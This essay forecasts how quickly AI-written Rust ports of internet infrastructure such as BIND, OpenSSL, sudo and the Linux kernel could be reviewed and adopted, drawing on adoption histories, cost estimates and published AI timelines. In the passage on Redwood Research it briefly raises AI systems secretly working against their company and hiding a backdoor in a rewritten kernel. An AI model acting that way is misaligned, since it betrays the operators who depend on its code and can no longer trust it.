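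*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person together with an AI closed without explicit review. About two-thirds came from people who didn't own the code they were changing, and these went through faster than changes from core members. It also reports that guidelines for AI agents are still scarce. Without a policy, maintainers who receive a 700,000-line port have to settle basic questions from scratch, such as who is responsible for the code and how much of it a person must have read.

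At Danjou's pace of 10,000 to 20,000 lines a month each, five people could read a 690,000-line port of BIND in 7 to 14 months. But five people who know BIND well enough are probably most of its maintainers, and they would have to neglect the version that the internet is using.

Linux has a written policy on a related question, the use of a second programming language. In its *Rust kernel policy*, Rust for Linux says that it never promised maintainers no extra work and that it acknowledged the burden from the start. The policy also lets maintainers who are new to Rust hold Rust code to a lower standard at first, so that they don't refuse it for fear of slow fixes. A lower standard may be sensible for a new driver, but it would be hard to defend for the part of the kernel that every server depends on.

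### sudo-rs: three to four years

The fastest of the well-documented replacements is sudo-rs, a Rust version of sudo. Sudo lets a Unix user run a command with an administrator's rights. *sudo-rs Headed to Ubuntu* (Aas, 2025) reports that the memory-safety project Prossimo hired two consultancies to write sudo-rs in 2022, and that users could try it in less than a year. BestHub's *Why Ubuntu 26.04 Switches to sudo‑rs* dates version 0.2.0 and the first security audit to August 2023. Ubuntu, one of the most widely used Linux distributions, made sudo-rs its default in October 2025 and kept it as the default in the long-term release of April 2026.

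Writing a usable program therefore took less than a year, and getting from the first audit to the long-term release took 32 months. AI could have shortened that period, since the developers were still adding features for much of it. But Ubuntu also wanted ordinary users to test the program, so the October release was a trial. The Trifecta Tech Foundation's *Memory-safe sudo to become the default in Ubuntu* describes the aim as having sudo-rs "battle-tested" before the long-term release.

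The trial revealed incompatibilities. In the forum thread *Sudo-rs is now default for Questing Quokka*, one user reported that his first command after upgrading produced complaints about three settings that the old sudo had accepted. The developers had deliberately left out some rarely used features. This made the program smaller and safer, and in July 2025 it protected sudo-rs from two vulnerabilities that researchers found in features of the original. But it also meant that sudo-rs could not fully replace the original for everyone. According to OMG! Ubuntu (2025), Ubuntu has kept the original available as a separate package, which makes the switch easy to reverse.

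### rustls: ten years and still partial

Rustls is a Rust library that implements TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. Birr-Pixton made the first commit in May 2016. Nearly ten years later, in April 2026, the library was at version 0.23.37, according to *Q1 2026 Rustls Performance Update* (Aas, 2026). Its developers are reserving version 1.0 for a release whose interface they can promise to keep stable.

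Adoption came first among programs already written in Rust. The popular web client reqwest offered rustls as an option for years but kept an older default because it worked for more users and sites, according to reqwest's developer, seanmonstar (2025). He made rustls the default on December 30, 2025. *reqwest v0.13* reports that by then, 93% of respondents to a survey of users of hyper, a related library, were using rustls.

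Programs in C are harder to switch to rustls because they call OpenSSL's own functions. The rustls developers have built a layer that accepts those calls, and Prossimo's *Rustls Gains OpenSSL and Nginx Compatibility* shows how to install it under nginx with five commands. The layer covers only the most popular part of OpenSSL's interface, perhaps a quarter, and in December 2025 Birr-Pixton described it as alpha quality. By default, rustls still relies on a cryptography library written in C and assembly.

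An AI could write the other three-quarters of that layer much faster than a few people on grants, which would probably remove the largest technical obstacle. Operators trust OpenSSL because they have years of experience with it. They would still lack that experience with rustls, but a complete layer would let them start gaining it.

### Rust in Linux and Android

Rust entered the main Linux kernel in version 6.1, released in December 2022, according to Machine Herald (2026). For three years it was officially an experiment that the maintainers could have ended. LWN's *The (successful) end of the kernel Rust experiment* (2025) reports that they agreed in December 2025 that it was a permanent part of the kernel. Ojeda, who leads the work, noted in *[PATCH] rust* (2025) that Rust kernel code was already running on millions of Android devices.

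Android could start using Rust before the experiment ended because Google decides which kernel features Android uses. Google put Rust code into service on a very large scale within the same three years that the maintainers as a group needed to agree that the language could stay.

Neither event replaced the existing kernel. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains its stable versions, expects more and more new drivers and subsystems to use Rust but doesn't expect the whole kernel to be rewritten, according to Slashdot's *Rust Will Save Linux From AI, Says Greg Kroah-Hartman*. On the kernel's present course, most of its C code would remain for many years. An AI that could port the code with little effort might change his view, but the maintainers would first have to want it ported.

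| Replacement | Usable or merged | Milestone reached | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| sudo-rs | August 2023 (first audit) | Default in Ubuntu's long-term release, April 2026 | 2.7 years |
| rustls | May 2016 (first commit) | Default in reqwest, December 2025 | 9.6 years |
| Rust in Linux | December 2022 | Permanent status, December 2025 | 3 years |

The rustls figure includes the time it took to write the library, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two.

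### Delays that faster coding can't remove

Ubuntu publishes a release every six months, and every second April's release is a long-term one. If it gives each new default one trial release first, as it did with sudo-rs, a port that is ready just before the last October release ahead of a long-term one waits six months to be in the long-term release. A port that just misses that October waits 30 months, however quickly someone wrote the code.

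Old installations last even longer. Free support for OpenSSL 1.1.1 ended in September 2023, but the software vendor GetPageSpeed (2026) linked its nginx packages for Ubuntu 20.04 to that version until August 2026. Packages built for a Linux distribution normally use that distribution's copy of OpenSSL. Newer versions of OpenSSL had existed for years, and when the vendor switched, its customers needed only an ordinary upgrade.

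Changes to a protocol are slower because they need cooperation. IPv6, the version of the Internet Protocol with longer addresses, dates from the 1990s, and operators still run the older IPv4 beside it. The name server BIND has handled the longer addresses since 2000, so name servers did not cause the delay. An operator gains little from IPv6 until others have it too. One operator can install a faithful port without waiting for anyone else, but would lose that advantage with a fresh design that also improved the protocol.

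### The cost of fixing everything

One rough model puts the median cost of using AI to find and fix most vulnerabilities in open-source software at about $1.9 billion, with a 5% chance that the cost is below $31 million and a 5% chance that it is above $168 billion. The mean is about $140 billion because a few extremely expensive scenarios dominate it. An AI generated the model and a person adjusted it, so the range is best read as a sign of how little anyone knows about the cost.

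The estimate's most important assumption is how much software needs fixing. CISA's critical projects contain roughly 103 million lines of memory-unsafe code. The median of $1.9 billion would be about $18 for each of those lines, or about 60 times what Bun's port cost in AI use, which looks too high for those projects alone. The median is more plausible for all open-source software, but most of that software is not infrastructure.

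The model also leaves out project setup, test equipment and the people who supervise and review the work. At Danjou's pace, reading 100 million lines would take 420 to 830 person-years, or roughly $100 million to $210 million at an assumed $250,000 per person-year. Even if kernel code took five times as long to read, the cost would be about $1 billion or less. Finding several hundred people who know the code well enough seems harder than raising the money.

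A third assumption is that the work happens once, but patched programs and ports would both need maintainers for as long as people used them.

Even the lower figures are large for this field. The European Union's Next Generation Internet program, one of the main public funders of open-source software, spent or budgeted about €340 million from 2018 to 2025. Funders also consider how a project is run. Birr-Pixton says potential backers of rustls asked for better governance first, because they wanted to know the project would survive the loss of one person. Rustls has since moved to the Rust Foundation. Funders would have the same concern about a port that an AI company produced in a month and then left alone.

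### AI-discovered vulnerabilities

The strongest pressure to move faster comes from AI systems that find security holes. Kroah-Hartman describes a flood of AI-discovered bugs in the kernel, and argues that Rust would catch many common mistakes when a developer builds the code, before a person has to review it. One of his examples is a Bluetooth bug that had been in the C code for 15 years. On one day in December 2025, by his count in LWN's *Quotes of the week* (2025), the kernel team assigned 159 CVEs to C code and the first ever to Rust code. Nearly all of the kernel is in C, so these numbers can't be used to compare rates, but the Rust fault could only cause a crash.

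Frequent security bugs strengthen the case for rewriting old programs. When such bugs were rare, an operator could reasonably patch each one and keep a familiar program. Keeping it is no longer the cautious choice if new bugs arrive every week and attackers can use AI to turn each published patch into an attack within hours.

The same flood of reports could also delay a rewrite, because each one takes time from the few people who would have to judge the replacement. AI can also write patches for the holes it finds. If it eventually finds most of the serious ones, the old C code will be safer and there will be less benefit in replacing it.

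Heartbleed, the 2014 OpenSSL flaw that let attackers read servers' memory, helped lead Birr-Pixton to start rustls. But it also brought OpenSSL more money and attention, and OpenSSL improved so much that most encrypted websites still use it. Whether a crisis leads people to fix the old program or replace it may depend largely on whether a tested replacement already exists, and in 2014 there was none in Rust. AI could make such replacements more common by reducing the work of preparing ports before anyone asks for them.

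### Redwood Research's argument

Fast AI progress may create other reasons to rewrite infrastructure. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use untrusted AI systems safely, considers them in *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* Redwood imagines an AI company with 200,000 copies of a superhuman programmer and asks whether the company would let them rewrite its routers, job schedulers and operating-system kernels.

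It gives several reasons why the company might. Faster code would save expensive computing time. New networking hardware needs new software, some of it critical to security. A company that feared hidden vulnerabilities in off-the-shelf programs might replace them all, which it says employees of AI companies often propose. Finally, agents work differently from people. Much of today's infrastructure gives up some performance to save researchers' time, which makes less sense when labor is cheap.

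The argument is about a company's own data centers, where one owner writes the code, runs the servers and bears the consequences of a failure. Such a company would need no approval from volunteer maintainers and could skip features that only outsiders use. This case is closer to Anthropic's rewrite of its API, which took four to six months to check, than to a rewrite of a public name server. The incentives could therefore lead companies to rewrite their own systems quickly while the public internet changed slowly. These private rewrites might still help public ones if companies released the code with a record of its performance.

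The author is "quite unsure" how strong the incentives are, and guesses that most efficiency gains will come from code that isn't critical to security. The essay also warns that if the AI systems were secretly working against the company, their new kernel would be a good place to hide a backdoor. Operators of public infrastructure have the same reason to be careful with a large body of code that no person has read, even if it was easy to produce.

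### Estimating the delay

The histories support different ranges for different kinds of software, all counted from the first version that passes the original tests.

| Situation | Likely delay | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One company owns the program and the servers | 1 to 6 months | Bun in Claude Code, Anthropic's API |
| Default in a major distribution's long-term release | 1 to 4 years | sudo-rs, Ubuntu's calendar |
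| Most traffic, for a faithful port of one program | 2 to 7 years | The same, plus old installations |
| A library that many programs call in different ways | Possibly 10 years or more | rustls |

The low end of the second row allows six months for checking and six for a trial release. The high end allows a year for checking and 30 months after a missed trial, plus a little for disputes. Sudo-rs, at 32 months, falls between the two. The third row adds one to three years for operators to upgrade, because the OpenSSL example suggests that the slowest take about three.

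AI should bring actual delays closer to the low ends of the ranges by speeding up checks and filling in missing features, and a serious wave of attacks could make some delays even shorter. Traffic may also move sooner than you would expect from the number of servers, because a few very large operators handle much of it and can run their own trials. Delays would be longer where volunteer maintainers refuse a port or have no time to judge it, and the records don't show an upper limit on that delay.

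The ranges are probably too optimistic in one respect, because they come from projects that succeeded and leave out ones like the safer name servers that have not displaced BIND. Birr-Pixton also recalls a complete, formally verified TLS library from the research program Project Everest. Parts of it are still in use, but as far as he knows, nobody maintains the whole library.

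## Published forecasts and target dates

The most specific published forecast of an AI rewrite gives an 80% chance that AI will port one large C project to Rust by the end of 2028. Bun's port nearly met the forecast's conditions in May 2026, but Bun was not written in C. Other well-known dates are either targets or forecasts of general AI ability, which leave out review and adoption. The newest of these forecasts give 2027 as the date for AI that could take over AI research, if nobody deliberately slows progress. None of the targets or forecasts gives a date by which rewritten programs will carry most internet traffic.

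### An 80% chance by the end of 2028

Ren and Khoja (2025) published more than 30 dated predictions in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* on December 30, 2025. Both work at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. They gave an 80% chance that an AI system would do a "security-focused C-to-Rust rewrite of a major open-source codebase" by the end of 2028, and set conditions that Bun's port can be checked against.

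| Condition | Bun's port |
|---|---|
| A large, well-established open-source project in C | No: open source, but in Zig |
| More than 500,000 lines | Yes: 535,496 |
| Complete rewrite in Rust | Partly: some C and C++ libraries remain |
| Passes the project's whole existing test suite | Yes, on six platforms |
| After several months, the open-source community mostly agrees that it keeps the old functionality | Unclear: in use in Claude Code, but without a regular release in mid-July |

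Bun's port misses the forecast's conditions only because Bun was written in Zig rather than C. Zig is close enough to C that the port is good evidence that AI could meet the technical conditions with a C program too. The port came less than five months after the forecast. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether someone will choose a suitable C project and pay for the work, and whether its users will agree that the new program does what the old one did.

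The conditions don't say how much human help the AI may have, whereas Ren and Khoja's predictions about video games require it to work "autonomously". A port with an engineer in charge, like Bun's, would therefore probably count. They also give a 70% chance that AI will make top-budget video games almost unaided by the end of 2029, which they estimate is hundreds to thousands of person-years of work. They give the rewrite higher odds and an earlier date, which makes sense if a port is easier than a new design.

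The minimum program size makes the forecast an imperfect guide to infrastructure. BIND, OpenSSL and Linux are long enough to qualify, but nginx and FRRouting are not. AI could therefore replace nginx, the web's most common server software, without fulfilling the forecast. It could also fulfill the forecast by porting a program unrelated to the internet.

To meet the deadline, a team would have to start porting BIND between mid-2027 and mid-2028, assuming the port takes three months to a year to write and check and the community then needs three to six months to form a view of it. That is feasible, but the team could not wait for models released in late 2028.

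### One person and the Linux kernel

Traders on Manifold have bet on a much larger rewrite, that of the Linux kernel. In March 2025 they gave a 43% chance that one person, with the help of AI, would be able to rewrite it from scratch in Rust by the end of 2030, according to the related questions listed under Manifold's *Will the Linux kernel still be an actively maintained project in 2050?* Bun's port came 14 months later, so the figure is weak evidence of what traders would think now.

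The kernel is about 60 times as long as Bun was. At the pace and cost of Bun's port, agents would need 22 months and about $10 million to translate it. That leaves enough time before the end of 2030, but it is a lot of money for one person. Running more agents at once could shorten the work. Testing thousands of drivers would be harder, because one person doesn't own the devices. It is unclear from the question's title whether the new kernel must support them all. A kernel that only had to start on one common computer would be far easier to build.

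In *The Future of the Linux-rs Project*, Lafalce (2025) writes that he has paused his Rust version of Linux after two years, certain that even thousands of developers couldn't finish one by hand within a decade. He now thinks the answer is to train AI models for the task. He gives no calculation, but his view is compatible with the traders' odds if AI does nearly all the work.

The same traders gave a 73% chance that the kernel project would still be active in 2050. A rewrite wouldn't necessarily end the project, since its maintainers could adopt the new code.

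### Targets at IFP and Microsoft

A target shows what its supporters think is worth trying, whether or not they expect to reach it. The Great Refactor's goal of securing 100 million lines of code before 2030 is such a target. IFP wants a temporary nonprofit with a single technical aim to do the work over three to five years, with a budget of about $100 million, roughly 70% of it for staff. A team that started in January 2027 would have to finish in three years to meet the goal.

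The budget comes to $1 per line, about three times the AI cost of Bun's port, so writing the code looks affordable. But IFP's expert reviewers could not read all of it, even if they did nothing else. At the salary assumed earlier, $70 million buys 280 person-years, and reading 100 million lines at Danjou's pace would take 420 to 830.

IFP expects the project to save about $2 billion. It assumes that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, that each incident costs $4.8 million, and that each vulnerability costs $3,000 to fix. Removing one would save $27,000 on average. The $2 billion total is consistent with about one vulnerability per 1,000 lines of code, if 70% of vulnerabilities are memory faults. But a port saves nothing until people install it. IFP proposes to measure success partly by adoption and to help maintainers who don't know Rust migrate.

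Galen Hunt, a distinguished engineer at Microsoft, wrote in a job advertisement that he wanted to eliminate every line of C and C++ from the company by 2030, using AI and algorithms together. Windows Central's *My goal is to eliminate every line of C and C++* (2025) first reported this as a plan to rewrite Windows. On December 24, 2025, it added Hunt's clarification that the work was a research project and not necessarily a goal for Windows 11 or its successors, so Microsoft has not promised to meet the 2030 date.

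Hunt's slogan was "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". Counting only the time spent writing code, Bun's port exceeded that rate, with 535,496 lines in 11 days, or about 1.5 million a month. Bun still had no regular release by mid-July, and including the time until then lowers the rate to at most 210,000 lines a month. Hunt also wrote that his team's tools were already working at scale on understanding code, which is easier than replacing it.

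### Decades for full adoption

Security researchers who study memory safety give much later dates. Watson, Baldwin and colleagues (2025), in *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety*, expect full adoption to take "likely multiple decades". The 21 coauthors include Hamed Okhravi of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where researchers were due to test the translators from DARPA's TRACTOR program. They offer a candidate timeline:

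| Period | Security-critical systems | Ordinary commercial systems |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2027 | Some new designs adopt strong memory safety | Partial protections spread |
| 2028–2037 | Nearly all new systems have it by the end of the period | New systems increasingly have it |
| 2038–2047 | Unsafe code survives only in a few old devices | Nearly all new systems have it |

Their main reason is economic. Making a product memory-safe takes engineers' time and disrupts a company's work right away, while the harm from a security hole usually comes later and falls on other people. Buyers also have no standard way to ask for memory safety, so companies see little demand for it. The timeline depends on regulators, insurers and government purchasers gradually putting pressure on companies to make the change.

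The forecast covers far more than internet infrastructure, including phones, cars and industrial equipment, and it doesn't require their software to be rewritten. Watson and colleagues would also accept CHERI, a processor design that stops memory violations as C code runs. Conversely, most internet traffic could pass through rewritten programs while millions of old devices still ran C, so general service could come long before full adoption.

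Watson and colleagues also call it "probably impossible in practice" to replace all the C and C++ in use, which they estimate at several billion lines. They wrote this 15 months before Bun's port, and the cost of writing code is now a weaker reason to believe it. At Bun's rate, porting a billion lines would cost about $310 million in AI use. Reading that much code would still take thousands of person-years, and many of the programs have no owner who would port them.

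Okhravi expects the most important parts to come much sooner. MIT's *Memory safety is at a tipping point* (2025) quotes him suggesting that a fighter jet's flight-control and munitions software could become memory-safe within about five years, with less critical parts following later. Starting with the most critical parts would also suit the internet, where a few programs handle hostile traffic for everyone. His estimate of "decades" therefore applies to the slowest systems and is a poor guide to when the first important ones will change.

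### Forecasts of general AI ability

The most detailed general forecasts come from the AI Futures Project. *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in April 2025, had AI automate coding and then AI research by the end of 2027. The group now forecasts when AI will reach three levels of ability.

| Level | Definition | Recent forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | The leading AI company would rather fire its programmers than stop using AI for coding | 60% by January 2030 (Halstead, August 2026) |
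| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human ones without AI | Likely in 2027 (all the authors, November 2026) |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI beats the best human experts at virtually all mental work | 35% to 65% before 2028 (November 2026) |

The automated coder is the milestone most relevant to infrastructure, but it is defined by the work of programmers at an AI company, who can quickly correct mistakes in their own systems. Such a company might do without its programmers while ISC still refused a port of BIND that nobody had read. A port doesn't require an automated coder either, since one engineer and a group of agents finished porting Bun in May 2026. The forecast date is therefore too late for a working copy, and it doesn't predict when organizations like ISC would accept one. The forecast matters more for porting 100 million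 lines, because supervising thousands of ports would otherwise take a great many engineers.

An automated AI researcher would affect infrastructure mainly by producing better models. AI that outperformed every expert could also review ports and write the specifications that proofs need. That would end the shortage of qualified reviewers, provided maintainers trusted its reviews. Linux distributions would still follow their release calendars, and operators would still be running old installations.

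In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group explained a new method in August. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they track the uplift minus 1 and assume that it doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimates a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The wait is then

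5 × log<sub>2</sub>((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

which gives May 2028. Changing one assumption at a time, using other values from the same post, shows how sensitive the date is.

| Changed assumption | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months, from surveys of Anthropic's staff | November 2027 |
| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
| Present uplift is only 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | Spring 2030 |

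The other two methods, based on METR's time horizons and AI companies' revenue, gave similar dates. The AI Futures Project takes some encouragement from this, but concedes that it may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed its views. One reader of the post objected that AI making programmers faster, by however much, doesn't show that it could work without them. The agents that ported Bun, for example, worked very fast but still needed Sumner's corrections.

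The group's dates moved sharply in November, after METR reported that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI itself is speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Their methods then give dates for a superhuman AI researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. Such a system could probably also replace programmers, in which case an automated coder would arrive in 2027 too, earlier than the August forecast.

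There are good reasons to be cautious about the new dates. They were published quickly, with a warning about possible errors, and rely heavily on a METR report that outsiders can't fully check. Mother Jones quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreeing that AI is speeding up the company's research, but adding that "it's hard to say exactly how much". *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the newsletter writer Zvi, takes fast progress seriously but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. Naam is more skeptical, and calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overstates by a factor of more than 100 the length of real tasks that AI can now do.

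### Which milestone each date refers to

The dates look contradictory in a list, but they mostly refer to different things.

| Source | Date | Kind of date | Closest milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | Forecast, assuming no deliberate slowdown | None directly; better models would help with a working copy |
| AI Futures Project, top-expert-dominating AI | Before 2028 (35% to 65%) | Forecast | None directly; could supply reviewers for large-scale rewriting |
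| Ren and Khoja | End of 2028 (80%) | Forecast | Working copy and most of an accepted replacement, for one program |
| IFP | Before 2030 | Target | Large-scale rewriting |
| Halstead, automated coder | January 2030 (60%) | Forecast, assuming no deliberate slowdown | Working copies of most programs |
| Hunt | 2030 | Research goal | Large-scale rewriting inside one company |
| Manifold | End of 2030 (43% in March 2025) | Play-money market | Working copy of Linux |
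| Watson and colleagues, new security-critical systems | 2037 | Expert judgment | Part of general service |
| Watson and colleagues, old security-critical systems | 2038–2047 | Expert judgment | Beyond general service |

Ren and Khoja's forecast and IFP's target are about a year apart, but IFP's target requires 200 times as many lines of code. Someone who accepts the 80% forecast should give IFP's target much lower odds, unless maintainers can judge hundreds of ports at once. Even Ren and Khoja's last condition falls slightly short of acceptance, since people can agree that a port works and still keep the original.

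### How accurate the forecasters have been

Three of Ren and Khoja's other predictions can already be checked, and all three appear to have come true.

| Prediction | Chance given | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2026 | 85% | Top score of 97.0% by September 1 |
| AI clearly better than most trained people at forecasting world events by the end of November 2026 | 60% | AI equals or beats the best people on standard questions |
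| AI does software tasks of 8 hours or more at 50% success by the end of March 2027 | 90% | About 12 hours in February 2026, at least 16 in March |

The second result comes from Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which attributes it to specialized forecasting systems and estimates that general models are about six months behind. Ren and Khoja had contrasted their prediction with one from the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, which predicted this would take at least a decade. The third prediction came true about a year early, although the 12-hour estimate had a wide margin of error.

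This is a good record, but three results can't establish that an 80% forecast from the same people is reliable. If the three questions were independent and the stated chances were right, there would be a 46% chance of all three coming true. Ren and Khoja also warn that their questions are closely correlated, so fast progress in 2026 would have made all of them more likely to come true. Each of the three depended on how AI performed on a test, whereas the rewrite also depends on what a community of programmers thinks.

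The AI Futures Project's forecasts have been both too fast and too slow. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised the figure to about 75%. In August, Lifland wrote that he was glad he had forecast a superhuman coder for 2030 rather than December 2028, the date his old model gave. By November, he expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In August, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as the one the group now infers from METR's report.

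Others underestimated the speed-up too. According to Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) judged it unlikely that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, a cautious forecast that has yet to be resolved. Claude Mythos Preview can complete 3.1-hour tasks at that reliability, and a working month is 5.7 doublings longer. If each doubling takes four months, AI would reach month-long tasks in February 2028, shortly after the forecast's cutoff. If each takes 89 days, the doubling time METR has measured since 2024, AI would reach them in August 2027.

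A date that can move by three years in three months is a weak basis for planning. But most of these revisions concern when AI will surpass researchers, and much of the evidence on porting comes from finished programs. Ren and Khoja's forecast is less likely to change that much because existing models can already do most of the technical work.

### Pauses, withheld models and security limits

Some of these forecasts allow for a slowdown in AI development and others don't. Ren and Khoja say that their odds generally take account of regulation, conflict and other unusual events. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what happens if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. To turn such a forecast into an overall chance, a reader has to add an estimate of how likely a slowdown is:

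overall chance = (1 − *s*) × *a* + *s* × *b*

Here *s* is the chance of a substantial slowdown, *a* is the chance of reaching the milestone without one, and *b* is the chance with one. Halstead's 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 is a value of *a*. If *s* and *b* were both an arbitrary 30%, the overall chance would be 51%.

AI companies paused some training and held back some models in 2026, but new models have kept appearing so far. *2027*, a piece in the newsletter The Random Archivist, reports that OpenAI published a system card (a safety report) for its model Astra 6.2 on November 17. A longer or wider pause could still matter, depending on what it covered.

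A pause in training would barely delay a working copy of BIND or nginx, because engineers could keep using existing models. It would delay an automated coder by at least as long as the pause lasted. A lasting slowdown would cause a longer delay; for example, if Kokotajlo's doubling time rose from five months to eight, his date would move from May 2028 to June 2029. A pause that also stopped agents from using tools would have the most direct effect, since agents can't port a program without compiling and testing it.

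The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Zvi, warns that AI companies have internal models stronger than any the public can use. For example, a volunteer maintainer of BIND could not have used the model that ported Bun until it was released. If companies use models internally long before releasing them, they could rebuild their own systems well before anyone could do the same for public infrastructure.

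Limits on security work, such as the safeguards that interfered with Fable 5 on ProgramBench, would probably slow the checking of ported code more than the writing, and checking already takes longer. For example, checking a port of OpenSSL involves writing malformed packets and trying to break encryption, which a safeguard could easily misclassify as an attack. Companies could avoid much of this delay by giving known maintainers special access, but somebody would have to decide who qualifies, and small projects might wait longest.

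It is hard to say how much time all this would add. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, tested AI systems on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" Astral Codex Ten reports that the systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, so their success on other questions is little help in estimating the effect of a pause. Ren and Khoja's deadline leaves some room for delay. If stronger models or security access came six months late, a team could start in late 2027 and still finish a port by the end of 2028, as long as checking it and winning over its users took no more than about a year.
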